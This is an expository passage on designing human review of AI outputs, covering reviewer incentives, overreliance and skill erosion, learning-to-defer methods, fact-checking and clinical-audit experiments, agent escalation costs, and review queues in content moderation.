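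However, their proof requires one payment rule to sustain effort at every error rate. An organisation that knows the error rate can spend less by paying for whole batches. At an error rate of 1%, it could pay the reviewer $200 for a batch of 100 outputs only if all of them are correct. A missed error still costs the reviewer $200, so a full check is still worthwhile, but the organisation now pays $2 per output instead of $200. However, it has to verify the whole batch, and the reviewer loses the bonus if the batch contains even one error that nobody could have caught. The batches also have to grow as the AI improves, to 1,000 outputs at an error rate of 0.1%.

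Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. With probability ρ, the organisation shows the reviewer an output that it knows to be wrong, and it pays a bonus, b, if the reviewer corrects it. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the bonus needed is

b = c'(e) / (ρ q'(e))

The bonus needed for a full check no longer depends on the AI's error rate. In the example, if 5% of outputs are planted errors, a $40 bonus is enough, at an average cost of $2 per output however good the AI becomes. Preparing the planted errors costs extra.

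The organisation has to know the right answers, tell reviewers how often it plants errors, and keep those errors out of the finished work. Reviewers must also be unable to recognise a planted error without checking it. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's outputs or reusing its past mistakes. Past mistakes are harder to recognise as planted because they are genuine, but the organisation needs a stock of them, and they may not resemble the mistakes of a newer AI. If reviewers can partly tell planted outputs from ordinary ones, their effort on an ordinary output depends on how likely they think it is to be planted, and if they can always tell, they stop checking ordinary outputs.

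The model also leaves out false overrides, which is a serious gap. A reviewer who earns money only by correcting planted errors has a reason to change any output that looks doubtful. In a yes-or-no task, a reviewer who reversed every AI answer would collect every bonus without reading anything. A workable scheme therefore also has to reward reviewers for leaving correct outputs alone.

The experiments used simulated reviewers, who chose their effort by the model's formula, to label data from a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US election and from a study of proteins. Combined with a method for choosing which items to label, the scheme matched the precision of the alternatives with about 80% less money on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. In another test on the survey data, the simulated reviewers put in only a quarter to three quarters of the predicted effort,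 and the scheme still gave more precise estimates. The simulated reviewers could not get bored, spot a planted error or game the bonus, so the savings with real reviewers could be much smaller.

### Duty, liability and reputation

Many reviewers check carefully without a bonus, because they take their duty seriously or fear for their careers. The formula helps to distinguish motives that weaken as the AI improves from those that don't. If a reviewer with no bonus would feel each missed error as a $20 loss, that feeling has the same effect as a $20 bonus. The reviewer makes a full check when the AI errs 10% of the time, but puts in only a tenth of that effort when it errs 1% of the time. Concern about bad outcomes therefore motivates less checking as errors become rarer, just as a bonus does. Pride in doing the check properly does not weaken in this way, because it applies whether or not there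 is an error to find.

According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the evidence is indirect. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite research showing that trained experts in aviation, medicine and process control rely too much on automation. They also cite *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a US court penalised a lawyer who had filed fabricated, AI-generated citations despite having professional duties and a reputation to lose. One case is weak evidence of how often this happens, and experts may rely too much on automation because they misjudge it, not because they lack motivation. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, link overreliance on AI advice to the incentives people usually face.

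Liability is a stronger answer to the paradox, because penalties can cost the organisation much less than bonuses. At an error rate of 1%, a $200 fine for each missed error motivates the same full check as a $200 bonus. A reviewer who checks fully in the example never pays the fine, so a fee of about $1 per output covers their effort. The paradox therefore depends on the organisation being unable to fine reviewers for mistakes, which Yin and colleagues assume by ruling out negative payments.

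Fines also have limits. The fine needed rises to $2,000 at an error rate of 0.1%, and to $4,000 if only half of all faults can be proved. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) models liability as a way for professionals to show that they can still catch an AI's errors. The model assumes that fault can be established half the time in legal advice and a quarter of the time in social work. The professional may also be unable to pay, or an insurer or the state may pay instead.

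Reputation depends on a record that others can see. Bauer reports that, even without liability, providers can have a reason to keep people engaged if clients observe verified rescues and failures, but does not model how this record develops. It develops slowly when errors are rare. Over 1,000 outputs from an AI that errs 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors will miss about one, and a reviewer who catches half will miss about five. At an error rate of 0.1%, both will probably miss none.

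Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that chooses whether a person or an AI has the final say. According to Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, letting people decide can be worthwhile even when the AI would decide better, because having the final say motivates them to pay attention. In the same model, a better AI can harm the organisation if people respond by putting in less effort.

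### When workers overestimate the AI

Reviewers can only respond to how good they think the AI is. Qi and Wang study a worker who has a fixed number of hours to divide among projects. Each project takes t₀ hours to set up. The AI then attempts it, and the worker spends t hours reviewing the result, which fixes a wrong output with probability 1 − exp(−t). An hour of review therefore fixes 63% of errors. In 100 hours, the expected number of successful projects is

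[1 − p exp(−t)] × 100/(t + t₀)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses t to maximise the number of successful projects, based on the error rate they believe the AI has. They know how large or advanced the AI is, but may misjudge how much that helps with their own tasks.

The table applies the model with a set-up time of four hours. The worker who overestimates the AI thinks its error rate is the square of the true rate, for example 20% when it is really 45%. The worker who underestimates the AI thinks its error rate is the square root of the true rate, so 67% in the same example.

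| AI error rate | Successes, correct belief | Successes, AI overestimated | Successes, AI underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 60% | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.7 |
| 45% | 16.7 | 13.9 | 16.4 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.6 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 60% to 45%, the worker who overestimates the AI becomes less productive than someone without AI. They spend about a minute reviewing each project, when an hour would be best. They get through 25 projects instead of 20, but 44% of the projects fail. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox and prove that it occurs whenever the overestimate is large enough. At an error rate of 20%, overestimating the AI does no harm, because even a worker with correct beliefs would skip the review.

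Underestimating the AI has a milder effect than overestimating it. The worker checks too much and finishes fewer projects than they could, but each improvement in the AI still raises the number of successes. Underestimation can even benefit the employer, who pays for the AI's use on every project and so wants workers to take on fewer projects, with more care, than they would choose to. Overestimating the AI moves workers further from what the employer wants.

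Even when the worker's beliefs are correct, the share of finished projects that fail rises from 14% without AI to 20% with the best AI in the table, because the worker gives up some care for speed. This increase matters for oversight, but a count of successes doesn't show it. The trade is worthwhile in the model, where a failed project merely earns nothing, but it may not be where wrong outputs do harm.

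Qi and Wang's paper is theoretical and does not estimate how much real workers misjudge AI. Experience may not correct these misjudgments, since de Véricourt and Gurkan showed that people who see only some outcomes can remain wrong about a machine's accuracy.

### Attention as a cost

Thinking hard takes effort even when people have plenty of time. Boyacı and colleagues (2024) model how a machine's input affects a person with limited cognitive capacity. According to Qi and Wang's summary, this input can improve overall accuracy while changing the kinds of errors people make and how much mental effort they put in.

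A standard economic model called rational inattention shows how this can happen. In the model, gathering information takes effort in proportion to how much it reduces uncertainty, and people gather only as much as the stakes justify. For a yes-or-no check in which both mistakes are equally bad, the best plan is to keep looking until the chance of being wrong falls to a fixed level, and not to look at all if it is already below that level. The level is higher when attention takes more effort or the stakes are lower.

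Suppose the reviewer accepts a team error rate of 5%. With an AI that errs 20% of the time, the reviewer catches 79% of errors and spoils 1% of correct outputs, leaving a team error rate of 5%. If the AI's error rate falls to 10%, the catch rate falls to 53% and the team error rate is still 5%. The reviewer has used the whole improvement to save attention. Missed errors now make up 94% of the team's mistakes, up from 83%. Once the AI's error rate reaches 5%, the reviewer stops checking, and further improvements start to reduce the team error rate.

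In the detection model, a reviewer demands more evidence before intervening when errors are rarer. If attention takes effort, the reviewer also gathers less evidence, so sensitivity (d') falls. A d' measured with one AI may therefore overestimate the reviewer's sensitivity with a more accurate successor.

### Skill that fades without use

Effort also affects a reviewer's later ability. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that chooses h, the share of work it routes through a person instead of leaving to the AI. The AI fails with probability π, and the person then has to do the task alone.

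In this model, a worker less skilled than the AI loses skill in proportion to γ(1 − h), where γ is the rate of erosion. The worker gains skill in proportion to φπh, where φ is the rate of learning. The failure rate appears in the gain because failures give the worker practice at doing the task alone. Skill holds steady when the loss and the gain are equal, which gives a minimum level of engagement:

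h_min = γ/(φπ + γ)

Bauer applies this formula to radiology with γ = 0.45, φ = 0.40 and a failure rate of 10%. With these values, people have to stay engaged in 92% of the work to keep their skill. If the AI failed only 1% of the time, the figure would be 99%, because they would get even less practice.

Singh and colleagues find that when workers cannot move between employers, a firm reduces their engagement as it expects the AI to become more reliable, because it will need them as a fallback less often. But when firms compete for staff, a firm may keep more skilled workers engaged to attract them, because workers prefer jobs that build valuable skills.

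There is some evidence that skills fade with AI use. Singh and colleagues cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who found that experienced endoscopists detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. They also cite Shen and Tamkin (2026), who found that programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library were worse at reading and debugging code unaided.

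Neither study measures γ or φ, and Bauer's list of sources for each occupation includes no measurement of φ. Bauer says the parameters are orders of magnitude, not estimates. The erosion rate for radiology comes from the colonoscopy study, which concerns a different job. Other researchers dispute that study's causal interpretation, partly because the number of procedures nearly doubled during the study. The erosion rate for software development draws on falling employment among young developers, which is not a measure of skill.

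The form of the learning term matters as much as the numbers. The term implies that a radiologist who reads every scan learns nothing from the ones the AI would have got right, which is hard to believe. If people instead learn half as much from checking a correct output as from dealing with a failure, a version Bauer also considers, the minimum for radiology drops from 92% to 67%. If they learned equally from both, it would be 53% however reliable the AI was. The prediction that better AI requires more human practice therefore depends on people learning more from the AI's failures than from its successes, and nobody has measured that difference for the jobs in Bauer's model.

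Singh and colleagues also assume that everyone knows when the AI has failed. Reviewers usually have to find failures themselves, so fading skill would lower the catch rate as well as the quality of the fallback. It would also raise the bonus needed to sustain effort. If lost skill halves the number of errors that each unit of effort catches, the bonus needed doubles. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) reach the related conclusion that productivity can fall as AI assistance increases if people's skills depend on how they work.

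## Choosing which cases a human sees

Review takes time and effort, and it improves accuracy only on cases where the person is likely to do better than the AI. Deferral is meant to send people only those cases and leave the rest to the AI.

### The deferral rule

Suppose an organisation can sort cases into kinds before anyone decides them. For each kind, let L_AI be the expected loss if the AI decides, L_H the expected loss if a person decides, and k the cost of the person's time. Sending a case to a person then changes the expected loss by L_H + k − L_AI. If the choice for one case does not affect any other, the organisation minimises its total loss by sending every case for which this change is negative. The rule is therefore to send a case to a person when

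L_AI > L_H + k

If every error causes the same loss, M, this means sending a case to the person when the AI's error rate on that kind of case exceeds the person's by more than k/M.

Suppose an AI and a clerk can both process invoices. An error costs $100, and the clerk's time costs $2 per invoice.

| | Routine | Unusual format | Barely legible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| AI error rate | 1% | 30% | 20% |
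| Clerk's error rate | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Expected cost per invoice, AI | $1 | $30 | $20 |
| Expected cost per invoice, clerk | $7 | $12 | $27 |

The rule sends the clerk only the invoices in an unusual format. This leaves 38 errors and costs $4,000, compared with 58 errors and $5,800 if the AI handles everything. If the clerk handles everything, there are 75 errors, because the clerk adds more errors on routine invoices than they prevent on unusual ones, and the cost rises to $9,500.

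The AI's uncertainty alone is not enough reason to send a case to a human. The AI gets a fifth of the barely legible invoices wrong, but the clerk gets even more of them wrong. Sending those to the clerk as well would raise errors to 43 and the cost to $4,700.

### Learning the rule from past decisions

In rejection learning, an older method, a program can decline to answer and take a fixed penalty. If that penalty is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the program should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the loss from the decision of the person who takes over the case, and called the result learning to defer. It reduces to rejection learning when that person's expected loss is the same on every case.

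Their example is a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising a form without pigment. Rejection learning would pass those cases to a doctor because the program is uncertain about them. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the program should decide instead. For the same reason, a program should defer less often on cases from a group that the human decision-maker treats unfairly.

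Training such a program is awkward because the number of errors changes in jumps, while standard training methods need a loss that changes smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "send to the expert" as one more possible answer. The program gives every answer a share, and the shares add up to 1. The training loss for one case is

−log(share of the correct label) − E × log(share of deferral)

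where E is 1 if the expert got that case right and 0 otherwise. Cases the expert got wrong therefore train the program only to find the correct label. Cases the expert got right also raise the share of deferral.

With enough data and a flexible enough program, minimising this loss leads to the deferral rule that applies when all errors are equally bad and review carries no penalty. Suppose the most likely label has a 70% chance of being correct and the expert has an 80% chance. The label's share is then 0.70/1.80, or 0.39, and the share of deferral is 0.80/1.80, or 0.44, so the program defers. Mozannar and Sontag note that their analysis can also include a penalty for each query to the expert.

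The method needs three things for each training case: the AI's input, the correct answer and the expert's decision. Many organisations have only the first two. The expert's decisions also have to cover every kind of case, because a record of past referrals doesn't include how people would handle the cases they never received. Madras and colleagues found real decision data so hard to obtain that they tested their method on partly synthetic data. They suggest that decisions from many people could replace those of one particular expert.

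One could instead train the AI alone, estimate separately how often the expert is right, and give each case to whichever is more likely to be right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough program, this also leads to the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag show how it can fail with a simpler program. Suppose the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the program can only separate answers with a straight line. If the program is trained alone, one line has to fit both groups and may do badly on both. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, the line can be fitted to the smaller group, because the expert handles the larger one. An organisation that buys a finished AI usually can't retrain it, so it can adjust only the deferral rule.

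Joint training also has limits. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, a 2025 paper on learning to defer, points out that losses of this type can miss a perfect rule even when the program can represent one. A more basic limit is that learning to defer treats the human as fixed, although people may decide differently when they know the AI's judgment or which cases it has already removed.

### Measuring how people respond

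*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measures this response directly and uses it to predict how well different arrangements will work. For a yes-or-no question, let x be the AI's calibrated probability that the answer is "yes", and let V(x) be the probability that a person answers correctly after learning x. (This function is unrelated to V, the loss from a false override.) Under the paper's main assumption, V(x) is a sufficient statistic, meaning it is all a designer needs to know about human behaviour.

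The AI alone answers correctly with probability max(x, 1 − x). To get as many correct answers as possible, an organisation that always shows people the AI's probability should let the AI decide when max(x, 1 − x) is higher than V(x), and send the case to a person otherwise. This is the deferral rule for when all errors are equally bad and review is free, except that the human error rate now includes the effect of the AI's advice.

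The main assumption is that a message from the AI affects people's accuracy only through the probability of "yes" that it implies. Under this assumption, people told "70%" are equally accurate whether the AI rates every such case at 70%, or half of them at 50% and half at 90%. If it holds, a designer can measure V(x) once, with the AI's probabilities shown, and predict the results of arrangements that show people less information. If the AI showed only a red, yellow or green light, the designer would find the average probability behind each colour and read people's expected accuracy off V(x).

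The shape of the curve determines how much to tell people. If it is convex (bending upwards like a bowl), average accuracy with precise probabilities is always at least as high as with vaguer messages. If strong advice makes people stop looking for evidence, parts of the curve may bend downwards, and withholding some detail can then be better.

### The fact-checking experiment

The researchers tested the method on a representative sample of US adults, who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The statements came from a database of 41,969, of which 65.4% were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had recalibrated probabilities and no internet access. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned the answer after each statement.

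In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability that each was true. They were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. When the AI gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better to copy it. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave 50%.

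People gave the AI too little influence mainly because they overrated their own evidence. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's evidence would add only 0.1. The radiologists described earlier instead underused the AI's evidence, giving it about a quarter of its proper weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may misjudge their own abilities but trust outside advice.

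The estimated curve was roughly convex, so in theory the best arrangement was to let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to show people its probability in all other cases. In September 2024, another 2,000 people judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The researchers had committed to these arrangements in advance, in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024).

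| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people get no case-by-case advice on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
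| People decide everything without the AI's help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points, although the differences together were larger than chance would easily explain. Two rows are weaker tests than they look. The third arrangement repeated the first experiment. In the arrangements with automation, the researchers calculated the AI's accuracy on the cases it decided, so only the prediction of human accuracy could be wrong.

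The three-signal arrangement is a harder test of the curve because it used signals that no one had seen in the first experiment. For the signals meaning "probably false" and "probably true", the curve predicted accuracies of 73% and 79%, and people achieved 73% and 78%. A method that treated human accuracy as fixed would have predicted 61% and 74%.

The best arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, and nearly all of that gain came from choosing well which cases people saw. Showing them the AI's probability on those cases made no measurable difference.

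Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also used the curve to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which was right on 86.4% of statements when it could search the web. The best arrangement would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, down from 2.3 with GPT-4o. These estimates ignore the cost of review. Each statement sent to a person would prevent about 0.03 errors on average, so sending the full 13.9% would be worthwhile only if an error cost about 35 times as much as a review. The 0.4-point gain is also uncertain, because the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

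### When people and the AI share evidence

The method's main assumption usually fails when people's evidence depends on the AI's, even among cases with the same true answer. Suppose, as an extreme case, that both see the same evidence and people are shown the message "50%". If the AI is at 50% on every such case, people are equally unsure and are right half the time. If the AI is instead certain of "yes" in half of these cases and certain of "no" in the other half, people are certain too, and always right. The message implies the same probability in both situations, so no single value of V(0.5) can describe people's accuracy.

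In the experiment, people's unaided judgements were fairly close to independent of the AI's, with a correlation of 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. Even so, statements on which the AI was confident were also slightly easier for people, which probably explains why people working without the AI did better than predicted. Amin and colleagues point out that the independence assumption is least suitable when the person and the AI share evidence, which is the situation their own model of overlap describes. It would fit poorly, for example, if a radiologist and an AI read the same scan.

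Even with dependence, an organisation can measure people's accuracy while they see the AI's exact probabilities, and automate the cases where they do worse than the AI. But dependence makes predictions unreliable when the organisation changes the messages or the AI. The projection for Sol may have this problem, because people and an AI that both search the web may find the same pages. If neither can find the answer for a difficult statement, people will add less than the curve predicts.

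### AI agents that hand over finished work

The same logic applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The simplest arrangement lets the agent finish, then either accepts the result or sends the case to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculate the reliability of such a system as

share accepted × success rate on accepted cases + share reviewed × success rate of review

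The READY framework is a method for finding the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target. Researchers used it to test 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, such as deciding from a patient's record whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in each case, and cases below a threshold went to review. The researchers chose each threshold on half the cases, aiming five points above the target as a safety margin, and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability also met the target.

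OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate working alone, but they needed different amounts of human review to meet a 76% target.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
| Share of cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Lowest success rate of review at which the system still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

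Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better predicted its errors. If the researchers had chosen cases for review at random, both systems would have needed review on nearly half of cases to reach the thresholds' 81% target.

No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review had a 90% chance of succeeding on each case, so READY's test applied a fixed penalty to every reviewed case, as rejection learning does, rather than a measured human loss. The assumption also capped every system's reliability at 90%, because the answers accepted without review were right less than 90% of the time at every threshold.

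Comparisons at a single target can also mislead, because some systems state only a few levels of confidence. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. But humans had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro used five levels of confidence, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to review.

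A system can also use a second AI's score, rather than stated confidence, to decide which cases a human sees. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study systems in which one AI drafts an answer and another scores it. The first AI revises its answer until the score is high enough for release. If it runs out of attempts, the task goes to an expert. Lowering the required score or allowing more attempts never reduces the number of answers released, but it can raise or lower their error rate.

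Their method therefore has experts grade answers in a pilot, and approves a combination of required score and number of attempts only if the grades show that its error rate is below a set limit. For a limit of 5% and 95% confidence, approving one combination chosen in advance requires 59 graded answers with no errors, or 93 with one error. Testing many combinations at once requires more graded answers. On questions about financial reports, the share of tasks the AI could complete without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as the experts graded more answers. About 1.20% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that accepted answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or automated at most 1.30% of tasks.

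### The cost of oversight along a workflow

Agents can also ask for help partway through a task. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) use an organisation's existing records to predict how often this will happen. They model each case as a Markov process, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current state of the case. In their purchasing example, the state includes the latest activity, the type of item, the value of the order and whether a person or a computer acted last.

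The agent escalates a step to a person if the state is rare in the records, if the value at stake is high, or if past cases took many different next steps from that state. The model measures this variety by entropy. Two equally likely next steps give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. If an automated step costs k_A and a human one k_H, the expected cost of a case is

k_A × steps per case + (k_H − k_A) × escalated steps per case

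The expected number of escalated steps per case is the sum of the expected visits to each state that triggers escalation. If an average case has 0.3 price changes, every price change goes to a person, and a human step costs $5 more than an automated one, these escalations add $1.50 per case. The model can also add a penalty for each error the agent makes on its own.

The researchers tested the model on a public log of 251,734 purchasing cases at a multinational company. They built a simulated agent from the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. At each step, the agent either escalated or chose the most common next step in the records. A chosen step counted as correct if the company had done the same. The predicted accuracy of the automated steps differed from their measured accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

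| Entropy limit | Escalated steps per case | Cases completed without an agent error, predicted | Cases completed without an agent error, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 40.4% | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 35.4% | 45.2% |

The predictions for whole cases were too low because the model multiplied the success rates of the steps as if the steps were independent. A case that had gone normally so far was more likely to continue that way.

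An organisation can use the table to choose a limit. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.25 bits saves 1.12 escalations per case, or $5.60 if each escalation costs an extra $5, but it increases the share of cases with an agent error by 10.4 percentage points. The looser limit is therefore worthwhile only if a case with an agent error costs less than about $54.

An agent can handle most steps while most cases still need a person at some point. Across the full log, a limit of 1.5 bits let the agent handle 53.3% of steps but only 7.1% of cases from start to finish. At 2 bits, the figures were 72.2% and 49.6%. An organisation that wants the agent to take whole cases off its staff should therefore look at the share of cases it completes rather than the share of steps.

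These results reflect the structure of the workflow more than the behaviour of a real AI agent. The simulated agent only imitated past behaviour, and the test counted any departure from the log as an error, even if it would have worked equally well. The test also assumed that people handle every escalated step correctly, although steps with many possible continuations may be difficult for them too.

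### Errors that never reach a person

A reviewer cannot correct an error in a case that the AI handles alone. Half of READY's cases were used to choose the thresholds. Among these, Sonnet 5 was wrong on 16.3% of the 50% of cases where its confidence was highest. Even if people had reviewed the remaining cases perfectly, about 30% of Sonnet 5's errors would have gone uncorrected. For GPT-5.4, the figure is 38%. Some of the Gemini models output a confidence of 100% on up to 73% of cases, so no confidence threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones among those cases.

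An AI's reported confidence may be least useful in the cases where people could help most. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and Hou, 2026) studied a quiz game played by teams of people and AI systems. When the people and the AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence was close to chance at predicting whether the AI was right.

An AI can also have a low overall error rate but a high one on a particular group of cases. If it decides 1,000 cases itself and gets 1% wrong, all 10 errors may be among the same 20 unusual cases. The system would meet a 5% error limit overall while getting half of those 20 wrong.

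Randomly auditing confident outputs can reveal such problems, but auditing 5% of them catches only about 5% of their errors. To catch most of the rest, the organisation needs a signal that detects errors in outputs the AI is confident about.

### Reviewers who see only difficult cases

The deferral rule depends on how accurate people are on the cases they will receive, which can differ greatly from their average accuracy over all cases. The clerk in the invoice example is right on 92.5% of all invoices but only 75% of barely legible ones. In READY's test, a clinician could be right on 90% of all audits but only 75% of those that GPT-5.4 sends for review, if they got nearly all the others right. That 75% would be below the 80.5% the system needs from reviewers.

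People may also decide differently when they know that the AI has filtered the cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky consider, but do not test, an arrangement in which the AI accepts statements it rates more than 58% likely to be true and sends people the rest without its probabilities. If people judged the remaining statements as they judged statements in an unfiltered mix, they would be right on 61.2% of them. The researchers predict 65.3%, because people who know that the AI has removed the statements most likely to be true will expect more false ones.

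Waiting and fatigue could also lower accuracy, and accounting for them requires a model of workload. People who review a stream of difficult cases get less practice on ordinary ones, which matters if they have to take over when the AI fails.

Once deferral begins, the organisation sees people's decisions only on the cases it sends them, so it cannot tell whether they would now do better than the AI on the others. To check the deferral rule and keep it up to date, the organisation can send people a small random share of the cases the AI would normally decide, mixed in with the rest, and record their answers before they see the AI's.

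## Workload, queues and fatigue

The basic deferral rule treats each case separately, but cases sent to the same reviewer share that reviewer's time. Each extra escalation makes later cases wait longer and may leave the reviewer less alert for them.

### Why a busy reviewer is slow

Suppose one reviewer can complete an average of 20 cases an hour. Cases arrive at random moments, and some take longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average time in hours from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

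1 / (reviews per hour − arrivals per hour)

When 10 cases arrive an hour, each takes six minutes on average, including three for the review. At 18 an hour, the average is half an hour, and at 19.5 it is two hours. At 20 or more, the queue keeps growing for as long as cases arrive at that rate. If the AI handles 100 cases an hour, raising the escalation rate from 18% to 19.5% quadruples the average time per escalated case.

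The delay rises so steeply because a reviewer needs spare time to catch up after bursts of arrivals. At 18 arrivals an hour the reviewer is free 10% of the time, and at 19.5 only 2.5%. Little's law gives the average number of unfinished cases as the arrival rate multiplied by the average time from a case's arrival to its completion. Here that number rises from 9 to 39. The figures also depend on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average delay at 19.5 arrivals an hour would be about one hour.

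A long queue delays work when every output needs approval, but it lets errors through when outputs take effect unless the reviewer objects within 30 minutes. In the same model, a reviewer who takes cases in order misses the 30-minute deadline on 37% of cases when 18 arrive an hour, and on 78% when 19.5 arrive. If that reviewer would catch 60% of errors given enough time, they actually catch 38% at the lower arrival rate and 13% at the higher one.

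### How many machines can one person supervise?

Research on robots asked an older version of the capacity question. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that name for the number of robots one person can operate at once, and relate it to two times:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot keeps working on one set of instructions, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to give them. If a robot works for 10 minutes on instructions that take one minute to give, one person can operate 10 robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe the same limit through attention demand, the share of the operator's attention that one robot takes, which is a tenth in this example. The same calculation would also apply to someone supervising AI agents that stop from time to time for instructions.

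The limit of 10 robots leaves out waiting. An operator with 10 such robots is busy every minute, so the robots would have to need help one at a time, with no overlap. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) lists three kinds of wait: while the operator solves a vehicle's problem, while the operator deals with other vehicles, and before the operator responds to a new situation. If our operator also needs a minute to work out what each robot has been doing, each robot takes two minutes of attention in every 11, and the limit drops to five robots.

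Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including waits lowered the predicted capacity of drone operators by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system where operators handled only exceptions, waits caused by losing track of the situation lowered predicted capacity by 36%. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report in *Fan-Out Revisited* that their newer model is more accurate than the usual ones. The original fan-out formula also measures only how many machines a person can keep running, not how good the person's instructions are.

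### Deciding what joins the queue

Human review is scarce in content moderation. In spring 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model how a platform should choose which posts its reviewers see.

In their model, the AI observes only a post's type, meaning the features it can extract. Posts of the same type may be harmful or harmless, and no amount of training data will let the AI tell them apart. Human reviewers see the actual harm and are always right. The AI keeps or removes each new post straight away, then decides whether to add it to the review queue. Its first decision stands until someone reviews the post, so a delay does harm only if that decision was wrong.

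The congestion-aware rule adds a post to the queue if

weight × avoidable loss ≥ number of posts of that type already waiting

The avoidable loss is the harm the AI's decision is expected to do over the post's lifetime if nobody reviews it. The weight is 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime.

Suppose there are two types of post, every post attracts views for 100 hours, and a wrong decision causes a loss of 1 per hour. Posts of the first type are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, so the avoidable loss is 50 per post. Posts of the second type are harmful 95% of the time, so the AI removes them all and the avoidable loss is 5 per post. With a weight of about 0.07, a post of the first type joins the queue if no more than three others of its type are waiting, and a post of the second type joins only if none are. When reviewers become free, they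 take a post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly they can review that type.

Lykouris and Weng compare the rule with an ideal benchmark that knows arrival rates and staffing in advance and loses nothing to waiting. Suppose one post arrives every hour and the reviewer can handle only one every two hours. If the AI decides everything, the reviewer's time is wasted. If every post goes to review, the queue grows until posts reach the end of their lifetime before the reviewer sees them. In the worst case, the average extra loss under either policy, or under any fixed threshold, grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime. Under the congestion-aware rule, it grows at most with the square root of the lifetime, so quadrupling the lifetime doubles the bound. No deterministic rule can improve on that rate. The guarantee limits how fast the loss grows but does not show how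 much a particular platform would gain.

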